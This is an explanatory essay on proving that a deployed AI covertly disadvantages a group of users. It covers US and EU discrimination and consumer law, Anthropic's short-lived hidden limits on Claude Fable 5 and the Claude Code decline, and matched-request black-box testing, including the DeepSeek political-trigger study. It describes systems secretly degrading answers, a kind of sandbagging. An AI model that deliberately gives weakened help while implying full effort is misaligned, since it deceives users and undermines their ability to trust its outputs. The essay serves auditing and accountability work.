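# What Evidence Could Prove That a Deployed AI Covertly Disadvantages a Class of Users

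## What a claim of covert disadvantage has to prove

Covert differential treatment means giving one group of users a different service from others without telling them. Sellers did this with prices, and lenders with loan terms, long before AI. It is harder to notice in an AI product because a chatbot writes a new answer each time and users don't see the answers other people get. The same is largely true of a hiring tool that ranks applicants or a shop that sets its prices by algorithm. The disadvantaged "class of users" may be a group the law protects, such as an ethnic minority or job applicants over 40, or any other group the system can distinguish, such as free-tier customers or a competitor's staff.

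People who suspect covert disadvantage usually make a single accusation, that the system works against them. That accusation contains several factual claims, and a court or regulator has to assess each one separately because evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another.

### The five elements

A full claim has to prove five things, each of which can be true without the next: that the AI treated users differently, that the difference disadvantaged some of them, that the difference was linked to their class, that it was concealed, and that the company intended it or knew about it.

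Suppose a company's chatbot answers tax questions, and immigrants begin to suspect that it serves them badly. A tester collects answers and finds that immigrants get 140 words on average and everyone else gets 220. This is a difference in treatment but not yet a disadvantage, since the shorter answers may be just as correct and easier to read. If the tester then finds mistakes twice as often in the immigrants' answers, they are at a disadvantage, but perhaps not because they are immigrants. The immigrants in the sample may all have used the phone app, which cuts everyone's answers short.

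Suppose the tester rules that out and traces the gap to software that sends some questions to a cheaper model based on their grammar. Questions with non-native grammar tend to go to the cheaper model, so the link to the class is through a proxy, a feature such as a postcode or a writing style that stands in for membership of a class. The claim might still fail on concealment. If the company tells customers before they sign up that a smaller model handles simply worded questions, the practice may be objectionable and even unlawful, but it is not covert. If the company has told them nothing, the claim can still fail on intent, because nobody there ever compared the two groups. The engineers wanted to save money on easy questions, and the software learned to treat simple grammar as a sign of an easy question.

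A company conceals a disadvantage in the weak sense if it does not tell users about it, as with the limits that Anthropic left undisclosed in its model Claude Fable 5. It conceals the disadvantage in the strong sense if it takes steps to keep users from finding out. A company can only take such steps if it knows there is something to find, so evidence that proves them also proves the company knew, which proof of silence alone does not.

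### Where a difference can arise

A deployed AI product is a stack of components, and any of them can treat users differently.

- The model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. A model may have absorbed from its data that a certain dialect goes with simpler answers. No line of code contains such a rule, and nobody need have written it.
- The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation. Software can assemble it separately for each user, so two customers may start from different instructions without knowing it.
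- A classifier or router is a smaller program that sorts incoming requests. It can refuse some, filter others, or send them to a different and often weaker model than the one the user chose, a practice known as fallback or routing.
- Account flags are markers that staff or software attach to an account, for example after suspected abuse or a change of country. A flag can go on lowering the quality of service long after the event that triggered it.
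- Subscription tiers give paying customers a better model or longer answers. Companies usually advertise this. It becomes covert when the real gap is wider than the advertised one, or of another kind.
- In a randomised experiment, or A/B test, the company assigns users to different versions by lot. Two people can then get very different service for no reason at all, and a tester with only a few accounts may mistake that for discrimination. An experiment can still burden a class if the company enrols only free users, or if one version happens to work worse for some people.

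We can infer a good deal about who could have known of the difference from where it is located. People wrote the system prompt and defined the account flag, but a tendency in the weights may have arisen without anyone designing it.

### Three states of mind

When a company's product disadvantages a class of users, the company may have made a deliberate rule that causes the disadvantage, discovered an effect it did not plan and left it in place, or never known about it.

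A deliberate rule that names a protected class is intentional discrimination in US law even when the company meant well. In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs with lead exposure to protect unborn children, and the Supreme Court held that the lack of malice did not make the rule neutral.

The known effect is the difficult case, and probably a common one in software, where teams constantly measure performance and ship products with known defects. The leading authority is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil-service jobs, and its legislators almost certainly knew that nearly all veterans were men. The Court held that knowing about a consequence is not the same as intending it. The state must have chosen its course "because of" the harm to women, not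 merely "in spite of" it. Under that test, a company that sees a gap in its error rates and keeps a cheap router to save on computing costs has acted in spite of the harm. But *Feeney* also allows a court to treat a harmful effect that was close to inevitable as some evidence that the decision-maker wanted it, though not as proof.

An effect nobody knew about can support only claims that don't require intent, and US federal agencies have been abandoning those claims.

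### Treatment, impact and how courts infer intent

US law calls intentional discrimination "disparate treatment" and uses "disparate impact" for a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others and lacks a sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. These requirements had little to do with the work and disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

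*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) summarises the current procedure. The worker first identifies a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. A statistical gap alone is not enough at the first step, because the worker must tie it to a practice. That could be hard when the practice is one component of an opaque AI system, but Title VII contains an exception that fits this situation well. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

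Disparate-treatment claims require proof of intent. Direct evidence of intent, such as an email, is rare, so courts let plaintiffs prove it with circumstantial evidence. The usual method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), and the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) describes it. The plaintiff first shows that she has a protected trait, was qualified, suffered an adverse decision, and fared worse than someone without the trait. These facts raise a presumption of discrimination because, if unexplained, they probably resulted from it. The defendant must then offer a legitimate reason for the decision, and the plaintiff can try to show that this reason is a pretext.

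Courts have extended the method from employment to housing and to race discrimination in contracts, so it could apply to a chatbot subscription. A user might show that she asked the same question as someone outside her class, on the same plan, and got a worse answer. If the company blamed a shortage of computing capacity, she might reply that its servers were idle that night. But the comparison is hard to make, because an ordinary user does not know what answers others received. The framework's future is also uncertain. In *Ames* (2025) the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to raise the presumption. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, added that the framework has no basis in the statute and confuses courts. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that the Court declined in late 2025 to hear a direct challenge to it.

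*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) addresses policies that look neutral but may have a discriminatory purpose. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for low-income housing. The Court listed kinds of evidence that bear on purpose: how heavily the decision falls on one group, its historical background, the sequence of events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure or the usual criteria, and what the decision-makers said and wrote at the time. The developer lost because its evidence did not show that race had motivated the village. For an AI company, the same kinds of evidence could include a skipped fairness review, a rule added the week after a complaint, and the chat messages of the engineers who added it. The company holds almost all of this evidence, apart from the effect on the group.

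### The European burden of proof

European law uses similar categories, but direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a listed ground, does not always require a motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British case, a council let people of pensionable age swim free. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay while his wife of the same age did not, because women reached pension age at 60. The council lost even though it had meant only to help pensioners. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the defendant cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

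The larger difference is who bears the burden of proof. Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that there was none, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, a US defendant only has to put forward a reason, and the burden of persuading the court stays with the plaintiff throughout.

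Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice apply this to opaque decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements that its workers could not understand, and women earned less on average than men. The Court held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a comparison across a relatively large number of employees shows such a gap, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a software developer of Russian origin who was turned down twice for the same job asked whom the company had hired and on what criteria. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could count the company's complete refusal to provide it among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. Neither case involved AI, but both suggest that a company with an unexplained gap gains less by keeping quiet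 in Europe than in the United States.

### Classes that discrimination law leaves out

Discrimination statutes protect listed characteristics in listed sectors. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but only in employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has its own list for lending. EU law bans age discrimination at work but not in consumer services, where a claimant has to rely on national law. No such statute protects free-tier customers, users of an old phone or a competitor's engineers as such. They must use consumer, contract or competition law, unless their class is a proxy for a protected one.

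US consumer law relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces and most states have copied in some form. Section 5 bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Neither test requires intent. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices also explicitly lets authorities stop a misleading practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence.

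For a few years, starting with a 2022 settlement with the car dealer Passport Automotive, the FTC tried to treat discrimination itself as unfair under Section 5. It has now renounced that theory in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The commissioners argue that Section 5 names no protected classes, sectors or defences, all of which Congress supplies when it means to outlaw discrimination. They also object that under the Passport theory a seller could hardly ever answer that consumers might have avoided the harm, because consumers would not know of the disparity. That may be a fair complaint about discrimination law, but in an ordinary consumer case the same point helps the user, who cannot shop around to avoid a downgrade that the seller hides. The FTC says it will keep using Section 5 for consumer protection,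 so a user who paid for one model and silently received a weaker one should still have a claim to bring to the agency. The claim would be that the model did not match its description, and it would not depend on who the user is.

A contract claim depends on whether the company delivered what it promised. Many terms of service reserve a right to change the product, so the company may have promised little. Competition law applies to differential treatment mostly when the supplier is dominant. EU law, for example, forbids a dominant firm from putting trading partners at a competitive disadvantage by applying unequal conditions to equivalent transactions.

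| Claim | Difference and disadvantage | Link to a class | Concealment | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Worse treatment | A listed characteristic must be a reason for it | Not required, but can suggest pretext | Required |
| US disparate impact | Worse outcomes from a neutral practice | Statistical, for a listed group | Not required | Not required by the courts; the Justice Department now disagrees |
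| EU direct discrimination | Less favourable treatment in a comparable situation | A listed characteristic must be the ground | Not required | No motive required in many cases |
| EU indirect discrimination | Particular disadvantage from a neutral practice | A listed group | Not required | Not required |
| Consumer deception | A misleading claim or omission that affects choice | None | Central | Not required |
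| Consumer unfairness | Substantial injury | None | Helps show that users could not avoid the harm | Not required |
| Breach of contract | A service worse than the promised one | None | Not required | Not required |

No row requires all five elements. A claimant who can prove the difference, the disadvantage and the silence may still have a good consumer case without knowing why the company did it.

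### How much proof is enough

Civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not. This standard is called the preponderance of the evidence or, in England, the balance of probabilities. It is far below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. For fraud, some US states require stronger, "clear and convincing" evidence.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations between expected and actual hiring makes it doubtful that chance explains the gap. Such a statistically significant result is evidence of a difference, but it doesn't establish what caused the difference or whether anyone knew about it.

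Courts generally apply the civil standard to each element separately, so a claim can succeed even when its elements are probably not all true. Philosophers of evidence have debated this for decades. If five independent elements each have a probability of 0.8, each easily meets the standard, but the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In a real case the elements are not independent. Evidence that engineers hid a rule makes it more likely that the rule exists, that it hurts someone and that they knew. The arithmetic is still a good reason not to call a covert scheme proven just because each part of the story is plausible.

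### The US retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it directs all agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact rules. It also tells the Attorney General to repeal or amend such rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, and orders a review of pending cases that rely on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department dropped disparate-impact liability from its own Title VI rules. In *Trump’s Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects that the department did so without first publishing a proposal or seeking comment.

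Other agencies followed during 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that limits ECOA to intentional discrimination. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in June (Insurance Journal, *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its own in July. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates the FTC's statement to 7 August. In October, the White House was reviewing a proposal by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

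The June opinion on Title VII contains the fullest version of the legal argument behind this. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to balance their numbers, which the Constitution forbids. On its reading, a disparity matters only as a means to "smoke out" probable intent. Employers would need only a rational business purpose for a practice, and plaintiffs would have to prove both specific causation and an equally effective alternative.

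The opinion does not bind the courts. It neither amends Title VII nor removes private or state-law claims (National Law Review, 2026, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). Impact claims also remain available under the Fair Housing Act, although the housing department, HUD, has proposed to withdraw its own test. That would leave the courts to work out the standard (Lehman, 2026, *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*). By contrast, fourteen state attorneys general declared in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own impact rule, which mortgage lenders have challenged in federal court. A suit filed on 29 October challenges the CFPB's new rule (Rouzer, 2026,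 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Federal agencies can compel companies to produce records, but they no longer want to open a case on effects alone, so in practice someone trying to prove covert disadvantage loses an investigator. In 2024, for example, the FTC accused Asbury Automotive, a group of car dealers, of discriminating against Black and Latino customers. In July 2025 it dropped the credit-discrimination count because, it says, it lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only with an impact theory. Private plaintiffs face the same gap between showing effects and showing intent. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over AI screening of job applicants, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional bias but let the disparate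 impact claims proceed.

Defenders of the retreat reply that intent is not so hard to find. The FTC quotes Justice Alito on judges' long experience of "sniffing out pretext" and cites *Arlington Heights* as a way to do it. That experience comes largely from cases about human decision-makers, who leave memos and contradict themselves under questioning. Rohit Chopra, a former commissioner, argued in 2020 that direct evidence of intent is so hard to uncover that impact analysis is essential, especially as machine learning spreads. Chopra seems to be right about differences that arise in model weights, since there may be no intent to find and the harm is the same either way.

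Statistics can still serve as evidence under the new policy. In a second opinion, on ECOA, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concedes that disparate impacts "may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination". But the agencies have grown more hostile to some statistical methods. Lenders and platforms often have no data on race, so investigators estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC now objects that investigators who do this are inferring the disparity itself before inferring discrimination from it.

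The policy may also affect what evidence exists. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintended bias. An employer that stops testing has no internal results for a plaintiff to obtain, and it can truthfully say that it did not know of any bias.

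## A confirmed case: Claude Fable 5's undisclosed limits

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and disclosed that Anthropic would sometimes weaken the model's answers without telling the user. Companies rarely disclose such a practice themselves, so the case helps show how much an admission can prove and what evidence is still missing.

### What Anthropic announced

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted partners, but has extra safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time.

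Anthropic described a fourth safeguard in the model's 319-page system card, where the developer sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but did not mention it in the launch post. The safeguard covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train the most advanced language models or designing chips for them. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original a day after the release in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic had written that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, rather than hand the request to a different model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

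The passage listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to change how the model behaves. Anthropic introduced these methods with "such as", so readers could not tell from the passage which ones it used.

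Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves more of the original text, including Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models.

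### The reversal

AI researchers began to protest within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about its effect on people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably.

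Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic backed down and apologised, telling reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its longer explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly, with very few false alarms.

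The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to an automatic fallback. The only remaining description of the hidden version is in the card's chapter on the model's welfare, where Anthropic calls it "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

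The early copies are important evidence because Anthropic soon overwrote the passage and press accounts were already getting details wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the hidden version switched users to a less capable model, which the original text had ruled out. An investigator who relied on that account would have looked for signs of Opus 4.8 in answers that came from a weakened Fable 5.

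### What the admission proves

An admission like this is strong evidence partly because a company has little reason to invent something that embarrasses it. It is also easy to use in a US court, because the hearsay rule does not exclude an opposing party's own statements. The later switch to a visible fallback would help a plaintiff less, because US courts do not accept later repairs as proof of fault. If they did, companies might be afraid to make them.

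Anthropic admitted that it built the safeguard to limit the model's effectiveness on certain requests, so nobody has to infer intent from statistics or the sequence of events, as courts do under *Arlington Heights*.

It also proves concealment in both senses. Anthropic did not tell affected users that it had weakened an answer, and it chose this design so that they could not find out what triggered the safeguard. However, the policy was public from the first day, so a developer who had read the system card knew that Anthropic might weaken some answers but could not tell which ones.

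How far that disclosure would protect Anthropic in a consumer case is debatable. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback and that in those sessions performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". The hidden limit involved no fallback either, so the sentence appears wrong for the few sessions the limit affected. A regulator would have to decide whether page 13 of a long technical document was enough to correct that impression, and whether the point mattered to a reasonable customer. It might affect which model an AI start-up buys, though it would hardly matter to someone planning a holiday.

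The admission is weaker evidence that any particular user was treated differently. Anthropic announced a policy and predicted how widely it would apply, but it did not identify any answer it had weakened, and it abandoned the policy within about two days. A developer who got a poor answer on 9 June cannot tell from the card whether the safeguard or an ordinary mistake was responsible, though Anthropic's server logs might show which. An outsider sending random requests would probably have needed thousands of them to trigger the safeguard once.

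### How much worse the answers were

The word "limit" implies a disadvantage, but Anthropic gave no figure for the loss of quality, either in the passage it withdrew or in the one that replaced it. The welfare chapter of Anthropic's system card reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, and that the model showed apparent distress. The version that Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the unrestricted model. This suggests that the launched version disrupted the model's reasoning less, but the evidence is indirect, because a model can give useless answers without showing distress.

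The loss under the visible fallback is easier to estimate, because Anthropic has tested both models. In one test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model, which is close to the work that the safeguard covers. Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of about 70 times and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. Part of the gap arose because Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further optimisation. On the hardest part of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored 29.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4. These results measure the effect of switching to Opus 4.8, and the hidden limit may have reduced performance by more or less.

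Secrecy could also make the same loss of quality more harmful. A user who sees that Opus 4.8 answered can switch to another company's model, but one who believes the answer came from Fable 5 at full strength may build on it or publish a benchmark score that understates the model's ability. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so customers may have paid double for answers that were no better than those from Opus.

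### A kind of request or a group of users

Anthropic's classifiers targeted a type of request. By that description, an AI laboratory would have received full-strength help with its payroll software, while a hobbyist asking how to build a pretraining pipeline might have received weakened help. Anthropic could therefore argue that it treated all customers alike and restricted one use of the product.

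But most people who make such requests build AI models, so the topic is a proxy for their occupation, much as non-native grammar can be a proxy for immigration status. Anthropic's own figures also suggest a heavy burden on a small group, which an average over all users can hide. If traffic were spread evenly across organisations, and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, then 0.03% of total traffic would be 30% of theirs. AI developers probably use Claude far more than the average customer, which would lower the share. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3%, still a hundred times the overall rate.

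Anthropic's reasons also refer to people, including "other AI developers" and the "actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic therefore seems to have adopted the rule because of its effect on that group, as *Feeney* requires, but discrimination law does not protect AI developers.

The class also had no clear boundary, since a classifier determined who fell into it. Anthropic expected few false alarms, but users could not report any because they did not know when the safeguard had been applied. An academic who studies how language models learn could not have found out whether Anthropic counted her as a frontier developer.

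### Safety or competition

Anthropic has a serious safety argument. In February, four months before the release, it had published its concern about accelerating less careful developers. The trade-off between secrecy and precision was also real, and Anthropic warned of more false alarms when it made the safeguard visible. The visible biology classifier had already produced annoying false alarms. The Understanding AI article reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

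Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, accepted Anthropic's right to restrict the model and found the cybersecurity and biology filters reasonable, if frustrating. He objected that Anthropic openly downgraded requests that might help someone make a weapon but secretly weakened its answers to those that might help a competitor. If safety required both limits, he asked, why was there no classifier to downgrade AI research requests in the same way? He described the limits as a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, quoted by Goldman, objected that Anthropic went on using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance while the imbalance of power grew.

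Howard's point does not quite refute the safety argument, because Anthropic said it feared developers with weaker safeguards, and it presumably does not count itself among them. Lambert's point is harder to answer. Safety concerns can explain why Anthropic limited the requests, but Anthropic says it hid the limit to launch sooner with fewer false alarms. Launching sooner is a commercial aim as well as a convenience for users.

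After the outcry, a spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a further reason, that foreign adversaries might use Claude to optimise their own chips. This reason was not entirely new, since the launch post had already mentioned attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude's abilities. The timing matters because courts tend to distrust reasons that appear only after a complaint.

Anthropic may have wanted both to protect users from danger and to hold back competitors, and the public statements do not show how much each motive mattered. A rival bringing a competition claim in the EU would also have to show that Anthropic dominates a market in which OpenAI and Google sell leading models too.

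The admission also makes other company documents weaker evidence. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points to Claude's Constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it trains its models to have. The constitution says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". The hidden safeguard made the whole system do the opposite while that standard remained in place. A published standard for the model is therefore poor evidence of what users receive once a company has added other components. Forethought warns that a company could use the same technique against a demographic group, a political party or one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

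### The decline of Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users had already accused Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. From early March, developers complained that it had become forgetful and careless. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that it could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* describes the main suspicion, that Anthropic had deliberately "nerfed" Claude to save money or free computing power for its Mythos models.

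Anthropic denied it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April, attributed the decline to three changes and said that "we never intentionally degrade our models".

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect | What Anthropic knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | A lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Users found the tool less intelligent | Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays |
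| 26 March to 10 April | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model lost track of its reasons | Reviews and tests had missed the bug |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation | Weeks of testing had shown no loss |

"Engineering error" describes the bug well but not the lower default. Anthropic made that change on purpose, knowing it would somewhat reduce quality, and announced it in the product, where users could switch back. Anthropic also deliberately added the instruction to keep answers short, but apparently didn't intend its effect on code.

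### Why the symptoms could not show the cause

In both cases, a user would have seen a model that did worse than expected. The methods also overlap, since Anthropic named prompt modification as one of the techniques for the hidden Fable 5 limit, and the instruction that harmed Claude Code was added to a prompt. An instruction written to save words can produce code as bad as one written to hinder a competitor, so a user can't tell from the output why somebody wrote it.

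Users looked for patterns that could explain the decline. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 session files and linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from view. Much of the January data was missing, which weakens any comparison of before and after. In the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the update changed only the display, not the reasoning. Both statements could be true, because the decline could have coincided with the update without being caused by it.

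Anthropic's three changes each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and erratic decline. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. Axios also raises the possibility that some users had grown used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

Circumstantial evidence of motive did not settle the matter either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong, then said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and finally admitted mistakes. Anthropic also conceded that demand had stretched its infrastructure. A shifting explanation can suggest a pretext in a discrimination suit, but a company that discovers three causes one after another will also change its explanation.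 A shortage of computing power gives a company a motive but does not show that the company acted on it.

The April denial deserves some weight because it gave dates, version numbers and a mechanism for each fault. But it was no guide to what Anthropic would do next. Less than seven weeks later, the company released Fable 5 with a limit meant to make some answers worse. That release does not make the denial false, since the denial concerned another product and an earlier period.

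Information that only Anthropic held helped to separate the possible causes. When one user submitted five bad sessions, Cherny, posting as bcherny, checked the company's usage data and found that every request had used the high reasoning setting, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. On the turns where the model had invented facts, it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Anthropic did not include that feature in the three causes it later published, so investigators may have ruled it out, or the list may be incomplete.

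## Testing the system from outside with matched requests

Outsiders can experiment on the system even if they can't look up the settings behind a bad answer, as Cherny could. They send it matched requests, which are identical except for the cue that signals the user's class, and compare the answers. This is a black-box test because it uses only the system's inputs and outputs.

Civil-rights groups used matched requests to test landlords long before AI. A Black tester and a white tester asked about the same flats and compared what the rental agent told them. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over false statements that nothing was vacant, even though she had never meant to rent. A chatbot is easier to test than a landlord because one person can send it thousands of requests. But its answers vary at random, so a single pair of requests proves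 almost nothing.

### Designing the experiment

To test the tax chatbot that seemed to serve immigrants badly, the tester first has to choose a cue that the user is an immigrant. She can state it outright ("I moved here from Vietnam") or phrase the question as a non-native speaker might, and the choice can change the result. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models on about 2,200 short writing tasks under several user identities. Google's Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. The gap fell to 0.6 points when the instruction was instead written in African American Vernacular English. Real users seldom announce their race, so a cue in the writing is usually more realistic.

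Matched requests must differ only in the trait being tested, which is hard to achieve. Haq and Saldías attribute the fall in refusals to a "dialect jailbreak", but their stated-identity prompts also included a line about the user's job, and their dialect prompts did not. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user self-described as Black, 116 times when the prompt was in dialect, and 95 times when it was in plain English with no personal details. So most of the fall probably came from removing the personal details.

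Adding words to a request can change the answer regardless of what the words mean. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing a single phrase from a coding request changed how often open models wrote insecure code. A tester who adds "for a company in Tibet" to one request should therefore add a placebo, such as "for a company in Portugal", to the other. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Withholding a real safeguard from the material given to a coding model lowered the rate of working, secure code by up to 8.1 points, while a placebo that only sounded like security advice had almost no effect.

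Accounts and timing can also create false differences. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) show a good way to handle both in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They compared the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps with the same companies' APIs, which developers' software uses to reach a model. They asked each question in a new chat with a clean browser profile and memory switched off, and rotated the trials among accounts on the same plan. Their software waited until every session was ready, then sent all versions of a question within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one side. In a test of class cues, the tester should also randomize which account sends which version, and in what order, to reduce the risk of mistaking an A/B test for discrimination.

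She then repeats each request, because one answer may be a fluke, and has someone score the answers without knowing which version of the request produced them. If the grader is another AI model, she should first delete the cue from the answers, since the word "Tibet" may itself affect the score. The score must also measure what matters to the user. *A.S.E 2.0* warns that code can look secure because it is broken or because it denies everyone access, so a security score needs a check that the program works.

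Before collecting any data, she should publish her hypothesis, number of runs and main comparison. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), which tested 20 resellers of AI access for answers inconsistent with the official model, shows why. The main analysis flagged seven of ten low-price services and two of the ten others. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if price made no difference, was 0.07, above the conventional limit of 0.05. Another analysis flagged seven low-price services and one other, which gave a p-value of 0.02. The paper reports both figures and identifies 0.07 as the primary result, but a team free to choose afterwards could have published only the 0.02.

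### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) applies the method to an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, a US security firm, wrote 50 coding tasks and told the model in its system prompt whom the code was for. Some prompts named a kind of customer, such as a financial institution. Others added a place or group, such as Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

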